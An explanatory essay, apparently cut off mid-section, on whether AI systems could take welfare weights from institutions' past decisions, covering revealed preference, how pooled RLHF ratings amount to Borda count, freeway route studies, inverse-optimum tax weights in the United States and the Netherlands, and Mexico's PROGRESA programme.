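# Inferring how AI should weigh people's interests from institutions' past decisions

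## The question and the ideas it rests on

A city's health department has money for one new clinic and uses an AI system to compare the possible plans. One plan would do most for people on the north side of the city. Another would do less for them but a good deal for people on the south side. The system's recommendation depends on how much weight it gives a gain to one group against a gain to the other. Engineers could set that weight themselves, or they could ask the residents. Another proposal is to infer it from public institutions' past decisions, such as which clinics the council funded, how steeply a government taxes the rich, or which patients an organ allocation rule puts first. Legislatures, agencies and courts routinely make such trade-offs, and economists have been inferring priorities from their decisions for about half a century.

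### Weights, and what one decision implies about them

Economists compare plans like these with a *social welfare function*, a rule that turns the wellbeing of every individual into one number by which they can rank the options. The simplest version, for two people or two groups, is a weighted sum:

W = w1·u1 + w2·u2

u1 and u2 stand for the wellbeing of the two groups. The *welfare weights* w1 and w2 represent how much the decision maker counts a gain to one group relative to the same gain to the other. If w1 is twice w2, one unit of wellbeing for the first group counts for as much as two units for the second. Only the ratio matters, since doubling both weights doesn't change any ranking. The sum also assumes that a unit means the same thing for both groups. If analysts record one group's health gains in years and the other's in months, the weights will reflect this difference in units,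 which will look like favouritism.

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding up wellbeing in this way. He proved that if a society's preferences over uncertain prospects obey the standard axioms of expected utility (roughly, requirements of consistency in ranking gambles), and it is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are, then it must rank prospects by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use his theorem to justify the same form for AI systems. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Equal weights satisfy it, and so do weights of fifty to one, so they have to be obtained another way.

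Suppose the city council once faced a clinic decision itself, before anyone thought of using an AI system. The northern residents are group X and the southern residents are group Y.

| Plan | Gain to X | Gain to Y | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3·wX |
| B | 1 | 4 | wX + 4·wY |

Plan A produces more weighted welfare if 3·wX > wX + 4·wY, which simplifies to wX > 2·wY. So if a council aimed to maximize weighted welfare and knew what the two plans would do, its choice of plan A reveals that it counted a unit for X more than twice as much as a unit for Y. A council with equal weights would have chosen plan B, which produces five units in total to plan A's three.

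Economists call this kind of inference *revealed preference*. They infer a chooser's aims from its actual choices rather than from what it says about them. The inferred weights are *implicit weights*, the ones that would make the observed decision the best available, whether or not anyone held them. The councillors may never have weighed X against Y, and the council may have picked plan A for a different reason, such as a mistaken forecast of what plan B would deliver.

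One choice yields only an inequality, so a ratio of 2.1 fits the council's decision as well as a ratio of 200 does. Economists use the word *identification* for whether the data, with stated assumptions, allow only one answer or several that fit equally well. More decisions usually narrow the range. Suppose the same council later funds a plan worth 1 unit to X and 5 to Y instead of one worth 2 units to X and nothing to Y. That choice implies wX < 5·wY, so the ratio now lies between 2 and 5. An AI system using this range could settle some new cases. It would accept a plan that gives X one unit and takes one from Y, and reject a plan that gives X one unit and takes six from Y. If the plan took three units from Y, the range would not settle the case. If a further decision implied that wX was smaller than wY, no fixed pair of weights would fit the council's record. Where a policy moves on a continuous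 scale, as a tax rate does, economists can get an exact ratio by assuming that the existing rate is the best one and solving for the weights that make it so. They call this the inverse-optimum method.

### Why AI developers face the question at all

A developer might hope to stay out of this by training on human judgements. The usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with people who look at two answers from a chatbot and mark the one they prefer. Developers pool the marks and fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score, so that the answers raters tended to prefer score higher. They then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. The fitting step commonly assumes the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer a to answer b depends on the gap between the scores u(a) and u(b):

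P(a over b) = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)))

The formula has one score per answer and no place for who the rater is.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters want different things, the scores rank the answers by *Borda count*. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a rater prefers it to another answer, averaged over the alternatives. This is equivalent to the voting rule of the same name, which awards points by position on each ballot. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly at random and a reward model free to assign any score to any answer, conditions that real training only approximates. Still, it shows that pooling ratings involves a method of *aggregation*, a way of combining many people's preferences into one ranking, and probably few developers chose that method on its merits.

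The rule matters most where a minority has a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Pooled feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which helps the majority slightly and badly hurts the students who need the money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of every 100 raters are well off, that information about the grant is worth ten units to each of the 20 poorer students, and that the other material is worth one unit to each of the 80 richer ones. With equal weights the grant wins by 200 units to 80. In the pooled comparison it loses by 80 marks to 20, because each rater gives one mark however much the answer matters to them.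 Strong preferences have extra influence only to the extent that they make a rater's choices more consistent. By the council's arithmetic, this outcome implies a weight on richer students more than two and a half times the weight on poorer ones, although nobody chose that figure.

Swapping in another voting rule does not make the choice go away. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options, which may as well be P, Q and R. Four voters rank them PQR, four PRQ, nine QRP, four RPQ and two RQP. Borda count puts R first with 25 points, just ahead of Q with 24, and P last with 20. Instant runoff drops the option with the fewest first places, which is R, passes its votes on, and elects P by 12 to 11. A third method, ranked pairs, looks at head-to-head majorities, finds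 that they run in a circle, discards the narrowest of them and puts Q on top. Each of the three options wins under one well-known rule. (Following the economist Kenneth Arrow, Conitzer and colleagues use "social welfare function" for a rule that turns individual rankings into a shared ranking, which is a different thing from the weighted sum above.)

A weighted sum of wellbeing at least takes into account the size of each gain, which ballots like these leave out. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how a developer could train a model to maximise such a sum, optionally with a limit on the harm to any person or group. They illustrate the results with people's preferences about matters such as kidney allocation and charitable food distribution. But their method takes the weights as an input, and past institutional decisions might supply them.

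Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that anyone who wants an AI system to follow society's views must first settle standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). He argues that designers cannot leave these choices to the machine, because any process it uses to consider them already contains an answer. He compares this to women's suffrage, which in the United States and elsewhere came about when men voted for it. His example of standing is a self-driving car, where higher speed suits the occupants, while lower speed saves energy and suits almost everyone else. Training the car on its occupants' driving habits denies standing to everyone outside it, and collecting more data on the occupants would not correct this.

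Baum was writing about systems that learn from individuals, but his point also applies to systems that learn from institutions. A developer who has a system learn from councils and tax authorities has made a decision about standing, because foreigners, future generations and anyone else those bodies overlooked will count only as far as the bodies counted them. Measurement becomes inference from decisions, subject to the same two conditions as in the clinic example. Much of the aggregation has already happened inside the institution, through votes, bargaining and office habits, and the developer inherits the result. Defenders of the proposal hold that public institutions have the authority to settle such matters and engineers do not. Baum describes one less flattering motive for deferring to society, which is that designers would rather leave the work of ethics to somebody else.

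Old decisions have one practical advantage over fresh ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who know how their ratings are pooled have an incentive to misreport their preferences to shift the model in their favor. A council that voted on a clinic twenty years ago had no such incentive. The advantage would fade once institutions learned that AI systems were studying their decisions.

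### Freeways, and where the method came from

The technique for inferring an institution's values from its choices grew in large part out of work on freeway routes. According to Econlib's short biography *Daniel L. McFadden*, a Berkeley graduate student asked the economist in 1965 for help with thesis data on where California's highway department had chosen to put its freeways. Economists then lacked good tools for analyzing choices among a few distinct options, as opposed to choices about how much of something to take. McFadden had a solution by 1968 and published it in two papers, a theoretical one in 1975 and an empirical one in 1976.

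The approach treats every stretch of freeway as a choice among candidate routes. The analyst records what each route would have cost and what effects it would have had, such as the time saved for drivers and the number of homes destroyed. These characteristics, each weighted by an unknown coefficient, combine into a score for the route. The analyst then assumes that the agency was more likely to pick routes with higher scores, and looks for the coefficients that make its actual choices most probable. The ratios between coefficients are the implicit values. For example, dividing the coefficient on homes by the coefficient on construction dollars gives the amount the agency would in effect have spent to spare one home. The standard formula for the probabilities is the one that AI developers now use for pooled ratings, extended from two options to several, but here the choices come from a single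 agency instead of many raters. Because the formula allows for some error or arbitrariness, one odd decision does not invalidate the analysis, as it could with the strict inequalities of the clinic example.

McFadden (1976), in *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, described the method as recovering a rule that the organisation behaves as if it were following. He applied it to the California Division of Highways to test the form of benefit-cost calculation behind the division's choices, the value it implicitly set on indirect benefits and costs, and the influence of political factors on the routes. The last test matters for any plan to teach an AI system from such records. If political pressure affected the routes and the analyst leaves it out of the model, the analyst will mistake some of its effect on the coefficients for a judgement about people's welfare.

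Later studies of road building suggest that the worry is a serious one, and that a good deal depends on who did the choosing. Eliasson and Lundberg (2010), in *Do cost-benefit analyses influence transport investment decisions?*, examined Sweden's transport investment plan for 2010 to 2021. Analysts had completed full cost-benefit analyses for 479 proposed projects. The government had insisted on 90 of these from the start, and the road and rail administrations, together with the regions, then picked another 149. On average the government's projects promised a net benefit of 0.45 kronor per krona invested, hardly better than the 0.41 for all the proposals together. The officials' additions averaged 0.91, and the projects that nobody picked averaged 0.01. (The two researchers had chaired the committee in charge of the analyses, so they had some stake in finding that planners used them.)

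The planners' selections followed estimated benefits to a fair degree, so Eliasson and Lundberg could also examine how the planners weighed different kinds of benefit against each other. Official guidelines set prices for comparing benefits, including 22.3 million kronor for a life. The planners' choices suggest that they gave freight more weight than the guidelines did, and traffic safety less. The government's 90 projects provide much less information about relative weights, because their selection barely tracked benefits of any kind.

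Norway's record is even harder to interpret. Fridstrom and Elvik (1997), in *The Barely Revealed Preference behind Road Investment Priorities*, fitted the same kind of choice model to regional road officials' rankings of their projects. Costs and benefits had a statistically detectable but marginal influence on the rankings. Eliasson, Börjesson and colleagues (2015), in *Does Benefit-Cost Efficiency Influence Transport Investment Decisions?*, compared Norway and Sweden and found no apparent effect of either costs or benefits on which Norwegian projects went ahead. In Sweden, benefit-cost ratios strongly affected civil servants' decisions, but affected politicians' decisions only weakly and only for small projects. Governments in both countries tended to favour regions where they had strong electoral support, and one member of the Norwegian parliament told Nyborg (1996), in *Some Norwegian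 Politicians' Use of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, that the party had backed a doubtful project out of loyalty to a campaign promise. An analyst who fitted welfare weights to choices like these, assuming they were all attempts to maximise welfare, would find high weights on residents of politically friendly districts, regardless of how much ministers valued gains to those residents.

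## Welfare weights read from income taxes in the United States and the Netherlands

Economists have applied the inverse-optimum method to income taxes more often than to any other policy. If a legislature has set a tax rate at the level it considers best, a tiny change in either direction should bring no improvement. An economist who knows how taxpayers respond to the rate can use that condition to calculate the weight the legislature places on people at each income. Income taxes are also more likely than road plans to express a considered public judgement, since parties fight elections over who should pay more.

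### From a tax rate to a weight

The weights that economists infer from taxes apply to dollars, not to units of wellbeing. Economists write g(y) for the value a government places on an extra dollar for someone who earns y, relative to a dollar spread evenly over the whole population, so the weights average one. If g is 0.5 for people who earn a million dollars, the government values giving one of them a dollar as much as spreading fifty cents evenly over everyone. g reflects both how much wellbeing the dollar brings and how much the government values that wellbeing. Even if a government valued everyone's wellbeing equally, g would fall with income as long as an extra dollar did less for a rich person than for a poor one.

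To see what a tax rate implies about g, suppose the government raises the marginal rate, the tax on one more dollar of income, by one percentage point on income between $80,000 and $81,000 and leaves every other rate unchanged. Everyone who earns more than $81,000 now pays $10 more, because $1,000 of their income falls in that band. The treasury gains $10 from each of them, but the government values each taxpayer's loss at $10 times g, so its net gain per taxpayer is 10·(1 − g) dollars.

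The change gives people inside the band a new reason to earn less, but not people above it, who keep as much of their next dollar as before. If people in the band used to keep 60 cents of an extra dollar and now keep 59, the share they keep has fallen by about 1.7 per cent. The *elasticity of taxable income*, e, is the percentage change in reported income when that share changes by one per cent. With an elasticity of 0.3, someone in the band who earns $80,000 will report about $400 less, whether by working fewer hours or by sheltering more income from tax, and the treasury loses the 40 per cent tax on it, which is $160.

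If the rate was already the best one available, the gain from everyone above the band must equal the loss from the people inside it. With T′(y) for the marginal rate at income y and f(y) for the density of people there, the condition is

∫ (1 − g(z))·f(z) dz = R(y), taking the integral over all incomes z above y,

where R(y) = e·y·f(y)·T′(y)/(1 − T′(y)) measures the revenue lost as people at income y respond.

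Optimal tax theory usually takes the weights as given and solves this condition for the rates. The inversion runs the other way. Comparing the condition at two neighbouring incomes isolates the people who earn between them, and gives

g(y) = 1 + R′(y)/f(y)

where R′(y) is the slope of R, the amount by which the lost revenue grows as income rises.

The formula can be read as the cost of giving a dollar to people at one income level. To give a dollar only to people who earn about $80,000, the government has to lower the marginal tax rate just below that income and raise it just above. People slightly below then earn more, which raises revenue, and people slightly above earn less, which reduces it. Where R is rising, the loss is larger than the gain, so giving the dollar costs the government more than a dollar. If the government has chosen its tax schedule well, it must consider the transfer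 worth exactly what it costs, because otherwise it would already have given these people more or taken money from them. So g is above one where R rises and below one where R falls.

Economists were inferring social priorities from taxes in the 1970s, but François Bourguignon and Amedeo Spadaro (2012) pioneered inferring them from a whole income tax schedule, using French data for 1995. Lockwood and Weinzierl (2016), in *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, follow them in using a simple version of the method. It assumes that people adjust how much they earn but not whether they work, and that losing income does not by itself lead anyone to work more. Lockwood and Weinzierl argue that the decision whether to work matters mainly at low incomes, while they are interested in high incomes.

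### What a top rate implies

The arithmetic becomes very simple for the highest incomes, where the marginal rate is a constant t. High incomes closely follow a Pareto distribution, in which the average income above any threshold is a fixed multiple of the threshold. A number a, the Pareto parameter, sets the multiple at a/(a − 1). In the United States a is about 1.5, so people above a high threshold earn on average three times the threshold. For them the formula reduces to

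g = 1 − a·e·t/(1 − t)

Suppose the top bracket starts at $400,000 and taxpayers in it earn $1.2 million on average, of which $800,000 is taxed at the top rate. That rate is 42.5 per cent, the figure the economists Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez used for the United States in 2011. Raising it by one percentage point takes another $8,000 from the average taxpayer in the bracket if nobody responds. How much of that reaches the treasury depends on the elasticity.

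| Elasticity e | Revenue lost to the response | Revenue left from $8,000 | Implied weight g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $887 | $7,113 | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | $2,217 | $5,783 | 0.72 |
| 0.4 | $3,548 | $4,452 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | $7,983 | $17 | 0.00 |

With an elasticity of 0.25, raising the tax rate by one point could take $8,000 from a rich taxpayer and give the government $5,783 to spend. If the government would neither raise the rate by a point nor lower it by one, it must value $8,000 in the taxpayer's pocket the same as $5,783 of public money, so the taxpayer's welfare weight, g, is about 0.72. With an elasticity of 0.9, the extra point raises almost nothing, so even a government that placed no value on the rich taxpayer's dollar would leave the rate where it is.

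The tax rate is the same in every row. A survey of the evidence by Saez, Slemrod and Giertz in 2012 put the best available estimates of the elasticity between 0.12 and 0.40, and even within this range the implied weight runs from 0.87 down to 0.56. Nor would an exact measurement settle the matter, because what counts for the inference is the elasticity that legislators had in mind when they set the rate. Legislators who thought the elasticity was 0.9 and cared nothing for the dollars of the rich would have chosen the same rate as legislators who thought it was 0.25 and valued those dollars at 72 cents. (This is one case of a general limit on what choices can reveal about a chooser's aims, for which there are formal proofs.)

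### American taxes from 1979 to 2010

Lockwood and Weinzierl applied the method to American federal income taxes over three decades. They used household income data from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which reports averages for eight groups, from the poorest fifth of households to the richest one per cent. They fitted a smooth income distribution to these averages, with a Pareto tail at the top. They then used TAXSIM, a tax calculator from the National Bureau of Economic Research, to find the marginal rate at each income for a married couple with two children. Their main results leave out state taxes and capital gains, and assume an elasticity of 0.3.

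Lockwood and Weinzierl compared the weights they inferred with a common textbook assumption, under which the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to what a person already consumes. Diamond and Saez calculated that, on this assumption, an extra dollar at the average income of the top one per cent in 2007 ($1,364,000) has 3.9 per cent of the value of a dollar for the median family ($52,700). The inferred weights were much more equal. In 1990, 2000 and 2010, the weight on the top one per cent was above 0.6, relative to a population average of one. Weights also hardly differed among the bottom 80 per cent of households, although on the textbook assumption a dollar at $60,000 should count for a third as much as a dollar at $20,000. Doubling the elasticity to 0.6, well above the usual estimates, still leaves the weight on the top one per cent in 2010 above 0.4.

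In 1980 the weight on the top group was much lower. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 cut the top rate on earned income from 50 to 28 per cent, and the inferred weight jumped. Perhaps Congress, or the public, had come to care more about the incomes of the rich. Lockwood and Weinzierl suggest instead that values had not changed and that tax policy came to reflect them better. The act also removed tax breaks and raised taxes on corporate and capital income, and rich people before 1986 may never have faced an effective rate as high as 50 per cent. Anyone who wanted to give an AI system the weights implicit in American taxes would need a view on which of these accounts is right in order to pick a year.

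The choice also matters well beyond taxation, as Lockwood and Weinzierl found when they used the weights to evaluate economic growth. American disposable income grew by an average of 1.5 per cent a year from 1979 to 2010, and much of the growth went to people with the highest incomes. To estimate how much of that growth Americans would have given up to have every group's income grow at the same rate, they multiplied each group's gain by its weight, added up the results, and looked for the uniform growth rate that would have produced the same total. With the 2010 weights, the uniform rate is 4.3 per cent lower than the actual rate, or about 0.06 percentage points a year. By this measure, three decades of widening inequality took away very little of the benefit of growth. With the 1980 weights, the gap between the two rates is three times as large, and doubling the elasticity roughly doubles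 it.

Recessions give a similar result. According to the CBO's figures, the disposable income of the poorest two fifths of households did not fall in the recession that followed the 2007 peak, because taxes and transfers cushioned it. High earners bore most of the loss. That recession therefore looks much worse under the 2010 weights than under the 1980 weights. An automated adviser using the later weights would presumably recommend spending more to prevent such a recession, because of a tax reform that had nothing to do with recessions.

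### The trilemma

Lockwood and Weinzierl present their results as a trilemma. American tax policy since 1986 is compatible with any two, but not all three, of the beliefs an economist might like to hold: that the inferred weights reflect society's values, that society has a realistic idea of how taxpayers respond to taxes, and that society places little value on an extra dollar for its richest members.

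If the weights reflect society's values and people judge the response realistically, then Americans value a dollar for the top one per cent at more than sixty cents for everyone, and economists have been wrong to assume that the figure is close to zero. If the figure is close to zero and taxes do express it, then Americans must believe the elasticity is between 1.0 and 1.4, several times the usual estimates. The third possibility is that the figure is close to zero and people's beliefs are realistic, but tax policy departs from what society values. In that case, inverting the tax schedule cannot recover society's values.

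Lockwood and Weinzierl looked for evidence to decide among these, but found no survey that asks the public to estimate the elasticity. Official estimates were low, between 0.1 and 0.4 in CBO reports from 1978 to 2012. Academic estimates for high earners rose above 1.5 around the time of the 1986 reform, but later work attributed much of the effect to rich people shifting income between years. So a legislator could have cited research for a very large response in 1986, but would have had trouble doing so in 2010, when the top weight was still high.

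Other evidence also suggests that policy departs from what the public wants. Only about 35 per cent of Americans in the General Social Survey, a long-running poll, agreed with statements that officials care about the average person and that average citizens influence politics, and that share has barely changed since 1977. In Gallup polls from 1992 to 2014, a substantial majority said that upper-income people pay too little tax. Political scientists, including Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, have found that policy follows the opinions of affluent people much more closely than those of people with middle incomes.

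Against this, Lockwood and Weinzierl point out that few policies get as much public attention as the top rate of income tax, which has been an issue in many presidential elections, so narrow interests should find it harder to capture than an obscure regulation. They also suggest that voters may have a sense of something experts find hard to measure, such as how taxes affect effort over a whole career, or may hold a principle of fairness that moral philosophers have undervalued. In a small experiment on the Gallup question, they split 200 people recruited online into four groups. Among those who first saw a chart of how much federal income tax each fifth of households pays, the share who said that upper-income households pay too little fell sharply.

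Each group had only fifty people, and an answer given just after seeing one chart may be no more considered than an answer given without it. Still, the experiment shows that the Gallup majorities are weaker evidence against the tax schedule than they look. Lockwood and Weinzierl call the evidence inconclusive, and add that if some decisive actor, such as a congressional committee, sets taxes to suit itself, the inferred weights are still informative because they measure how far that actor has moved policy from what others want. This is a fair defence of the method as a tool for studying politics, but it doesn't help a developer decide how an AI system should treat people, because the developer would then be copying that actor's priorities.

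### The same numbers as prices

Hendren (2020), in *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, interprets the weights as the cost to the government of giving a dollar to people at each income level, which avoids the question of whose values they express. He estimated them from every American income tax return for 2012 and found that they decline from about 1.15 at the bottom of the income distribution to about 0.65 at the top. If the government gives high earners a dollar by lowering their marginal tax rates, they report more income and pay tax on it, so the cut costs only about 65 cents. If it gives low earners a dollar by expanding the earned income tax credit, a wage subsidy for the working poor, some of them adjust their earnings to get more of the credit, so the expansion costs about $1.15.

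Taking a dollar from the poor would therefore save the government enough to give the rich $1.77, which is 1.15 divided by 0.65. A regulation that brought rich households $1.50 for every dollar it cost poor ones would be a bad way of helping the rich, even though the gains exceed the losses, because the government could already give the rich $1.77 per dollar by making taxes less progressive. The weighted gain, 1.50 × 0.65, is also smaller than the weighted loss, 1 × 1.15. A regulation that brought the rich $2 for each dollar lost by the poor would pass, since the government could combine it with a tax change that compensated the poor and left everyone better off. The test builds on an idea that the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed around 1940, that a change is efficient if the winners could compensate the losers. Hendren adds the cost of carrying out that compensation.

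On this reading, the weights describe what it costs to move money between people under the existing tax schedule, whether or not Congress chose that schedule wisely or with a consistent aim. They depend on how taxpayers actually respond, whereas the other reading depends on how legislators thought they would respond. Better data on taxpayers' responses can therefore improve Hendren's figures, but not an inference about legislators' values. The direction of the result is also fairly secure. Hendren shows from the shape of the income distribution that the weights are generally above one for people with incomes below about $43,000 and below one for people with higher incomes. This holds whatever the size of the elasticity, which determines how far the weights are from one.

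The two readings can lead to different decisions. An AI system that compares public projects could use Hendren's weights without taking a position on what the poor deserve, provided that the government can and will adjust taxes afterwards to compensate those who lose. If no compensation follows, the poor are left worse off, and whether the gain to the rich justifies their loss is a moral question that can't be settled with a price. A system that had to decide which of two patients to treat could not use the weights at all, because adjusting taxes can't move health from one person to another.

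### Negative weights and the Dutch parties

The formula for top incomes gives a negative welfare weight when the tax rate is higher than 1/(1 + a·e), the rate that raises the most revenue. Above that rate, a further increase makes the rich pay less in total, because their reported income shrinks faster than the rate rises. A government that keeps the rate there on purpose is giving up revenue to make rich people worse off. Zoutman, Jacobs and Jongen (2016), in *Redistributive Politics and the Tyranny of the Middle Class*, point out that lowering the rate slightly would then make everyone better off, since the rich would keep more and the treasury would have more to spend on others. An AI system that took a negative weight literally would approve a plan whose only effect was to harm the rich.

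The revenue-maximising top tax rate, above which the implied weight on the richest is negative, depends on how many very rich people there are. Top incomes thin out much faster in the Netherlands, where the Pareto parameter is about 3.2, than in the United States. At an elasticity of 0.25, the simple formula puts the revenue-maximising rate at about 73 per cent for the United States and 56 per cent for the Netherlands. A top rate of 57 per cent would therefore imply a weight of 0.5 on the richest Americans and slightly below zero on the richest Dutch. Two legislatures that had not looked closely at their own income distributions could pass the same rate, for the same reasons and with the same beliefs about taxpayers, and an analyst would attribute quite different values to them.

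The Dutch weights come from Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman (2017), *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties*, a later version of the same study. Before every national election since 1986, the major Dutch parties have submitted detailed tax and spending plans to CPB, the country's non-partisan bureau for economic policy analysis, which publishes estimates of the plans' effects. This unusual custom makes it possible to examine parties as well as governments. The plans also matter after the vote, since 92 per cent of the measures in the 2012 coalition agreement had appeared in a party's election programme.

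Jacobs and colleagues studied the plans of four parties for the 2002 election: the Socialist Party, the Labour Party, the Christian Democrats and the conservative-liberal VVD. They used earnings data on 29,229 employees, along with the official tax calculator and the behavioural elasticities that CPB had applied to the parties' plans. Using CPB's elasticities considerably eases the difficulty about beliefs, because even if a party privately disagreed with them, the press and its rivals would judge its plans by them. Unlike Lockwood and Weinzierl, Jacobs and colleagues allowed for people deciding whether to work at all, and found that this made very little difference to the weights.

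As their reputations suggest, all four parties gave more weight to the poor than to the rich, and the two left-wing parties gave more to the poor and less to the rich than the two right-wing ones did. But in every programme the weight rose from the working poor to the middle of the income distribution. In the existing system, which the programmes modified only slightly, the weight rose until about the 25th percentile, stayed roughly level until about the median, and then fell to slightly below zero at the top. Taken at face value, this means that even the Socialists thought a euro did more good for a middle earner than for a low-paid worker.

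When Jacobs and colleagues assume elasticities half as large, the negative weight on top earners disappears but the extra weight on middle earners remains. They also found this extra weight in separate calculations for single people, single parents and couples. It comes from the shape of the tax schedule combined with the shape of the income distribution. As Dutch workers move from low to middling earnings, they lose housing and child subsidies, so their effective marginal rate rises. The number of people at each income also rises over this range. Both increase R(y), the revenue lost to people's responses, and where R(y) rises the formula gives a weight above one. The extra weight is quite possibly a by-product of many separate decisions about who should get subsidies, rather than the result of anyone in the Netherlands deciding that middle earners matter most.

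The Socialist programme contains a clearer case. The party wanted to withdraw a child subsidy completely at an income of €90,000, and the inferred weights rise sharply and then fall sharply around that figure, as though the party cared far more about families just below the line than about those just above it. Anyone who has designed a benefit will recognise that the cut-off had to go somewhere, but a learning system that had only the schedule could not tell whether it reflected a conviction about whose interests matter more.

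Jacobs and colleagues were struck most by the high weight on middle incomes, but also by how little most parties wanted to change the existing system. The Socialists proposed a 72 per cent rate on incomes above €213,358 and a 5 per cent increase in social assistance benefits, while the VVD wanted to cut the top rate by three percentage points. Yet on a measure that compares the spread of each party's weights with the spread under the existing system, the Socialists departed from that system by 14 per cent, the Christian Democrats by 5, and Labour and the VVD by only 2 to 3. In the 2016 version of the study, Jacobs and colleagues concluded that Dutch debates about redistribution mostly lacked substance.

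The similarity could also reflect agreement. A tax system that survives many elections may be acceptable to most people, and if so, its weights would have a better claim to represent society than any single party's. Jacobs and colleagues think politics explains more, because parties compete for the many middle-income voters, expect to need coalition partners after the election, and face resistance from groups that benefit from existing rules. They therefore call the weights political weights rather than social welfare weights, and say they combine what a party wants for people with what it does to win votes and enter government. They also consider other explanations. For example, parties may value work for its own sake and keep taxes on low-paid workers down to encourage it, in which case the method understates how much the parties care about the poor.

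Whichever explanation is right, four parties with openly different aims produced nearly the same weights because each started from the same inherited tax schedule and changed it only a little. Most of what an analyst infers from any one party's programme therefore reflects the choices of earlier governments. The changes a party proposes seem to be better evidence of its values than the schedule it ends up with, although a party could propose a small change out of timidity as easily as out of satisfaction with the existing schedule.

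### Separating values from political power

Since the weights combine what citizens value with how much influence each of them has, an obvious next step is to measure influence separately and remove it. Le Grand, Ragot and Rodrigues (2025), in *The Welfare of Nations*, attempt this for the United States and France. In their model each income group has its own view of how much the government should count the wellbeing of every group, including itself. The government adds up these views, giving more weight to groups with more political power. With only two groups, rich and poor, the weight on the rich would be

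w(rich) = P(rich)·v(rich, rich) + P(poor)·v(poor, rich)

where P stands for a group's political power and v(poor, rich), for instance, is the weight that poor citizens think the rich should have. A matching equation gives the weight on the poor. The tax system provides information about the left-hand side of these equations only.

To estimate that side, Le Grand and colleagues extend the inverse-optimum method to an economy in which people save, face uncertain earnings and cannot borrow freely. They infer the weights from public debt and taxes on capital, labour and consumption, setting the model to match each country's tax system and inequality from 1995 to 2007. The model has ten weights to find, one for each level of earning power, but the five numbers that describe fiscal policy put only two restrictions on them. Le Grand and colleagues therefore assume that the weights lie on a smooth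 curve with three parameters, which the two restrictions and a choice of scale determine exactly. Some of the shape of the result therefore comes from the assumed curve.

Le Grand and colleagues find that American weights rise steadily with earning power, while French weights form a U, with the middle lowest. The American result is compatible with Hendren's finding that the weights fall, because his weights apply to dollars and theirs apply to wellbeing, as in the clinic example. They also assume that an extra dollar does much less for people who already have a lot. On that assumption, someone who consumes four times as much as another person gets about a twelfth as much wellbeing from an extra dollar. If the tax system gives the richer person's dollar half the weight of the poorer person's, it implies that the richer person's wellbeing counts about six times as much. When Le Grand and colleagues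 convert their American weights into weights on dollars, the weights decline over most of the income range, much like Hendren's. France shows a similar decline, so two countries can have similar weights on dollars but very different weights on wellbeing. A developer who copied weights from one kind of study into a system built for the other would make a large mistake with no sign that anything was wrong.

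Le Grand and colleagues also asked what taxes the United States would have if it kept its own economy but adopted the French weights. The Gini coefficient for wealth, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1, would fall from 0.78 to 0.63, below the French level. They conclude that social preferences are a main driver of tax systems and inequality. But the resulting tax system would resemble neither country's. The tax on capital would fall from 36 to 9 per cent, taxes on wages would become far more progressive than in France, and public debt would rise from 63 to 299 per cent of national income. The weights that reproduce France's taxes in the French economy produce very different taxes in the American one, which is a reason for caution about applying weights inferred in one setting to another.

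Separating the estimated weights into values and power requires two further assumptions. First, Le Grand and colleagues measure a group's power by its turnout in a presidential election, using the American vote of 2008 and the French vote of 2007. Turnout rises with income in both countries. Second, because many sets of values would still fit, they choose the set closest to each group caring only about itself. Under these assumptions, they find that the American middle class mostly favours giving more weight to high earners, and that French views lean towards the poor at the lower end of the income scale and towards the rich at the upper end. They also report that people in both countries care most about their own group, but this largely follows from selecting values close to self-interest.

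The invented case of two groups shows that the interpretation of the weights depends on how political power is measured. Suppose that taxes imply a weight of 0.6 on the rich and 0.4 on the poor. If the rich hold 60 per cent of political power, everyone may be entirely selfish, and the weights reflect only who has influence. If power is equal, the same taxes could mean that the rich care only about themselves while the poor give a fifth of their concern to the rich. In an earlier draft of the paper, Le Grand, Ragot and Rodrigues (2024) gave every citizen equal power and acknowledged that their method could not detect lobbying or unequal turnout, so the effects of both would end up in the estimated weights. The later version improves on this by using information from outside the tax system.

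However, turnout is a narrow measure of influence. It leaves out lobbying, and Le Grand and colleagues exclude campaign donations because they are too small in France to allow a comparison. If rich Americans have more influence over tax law than their voting rates suggest, as the work of Gilens and Page indicates, the calculation attributes the effect of that extra influence to citizens' values. Poorer voters will then appear to have a concern for the rich that they may not have.

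## Whom Mexico's PROGRESA cash transfers favoured

An income tax depends mainly on how much a person earns, and economists who invert it look at one outcome, how much money the person keeps. When governments decide who gets a benefit, they often use many facts about people. A welfare office may look at a family's size, its housing and the parents' schooling, and its help may change what the family eats, how often the children are ill and whether they go to school. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) extends the inverse-optimum idea to such decisions. Its test case is PROGRESA, a programme that Mexico's federal government launched in 1997 to pay cash to poor families.

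The payments averaged 197 pesos a month, about $20 at the time. To receive them, families had to make regular visits to the doctor or keep their children in school, and about 99 per cent of enrolled families met the conditions. Within each poor village, officials ranked households by a poverty score. They first classified each household as poor or not poor by its income per head, then used a statistical procedure to predict that classification from facts such as family structure, indigenous language, occupation and housing materials. Finally, they took the list of eligible households to a village meeting, which led to a few changes. Björkegren and colleagues ask which welfare weights would justify the resulting ranking.

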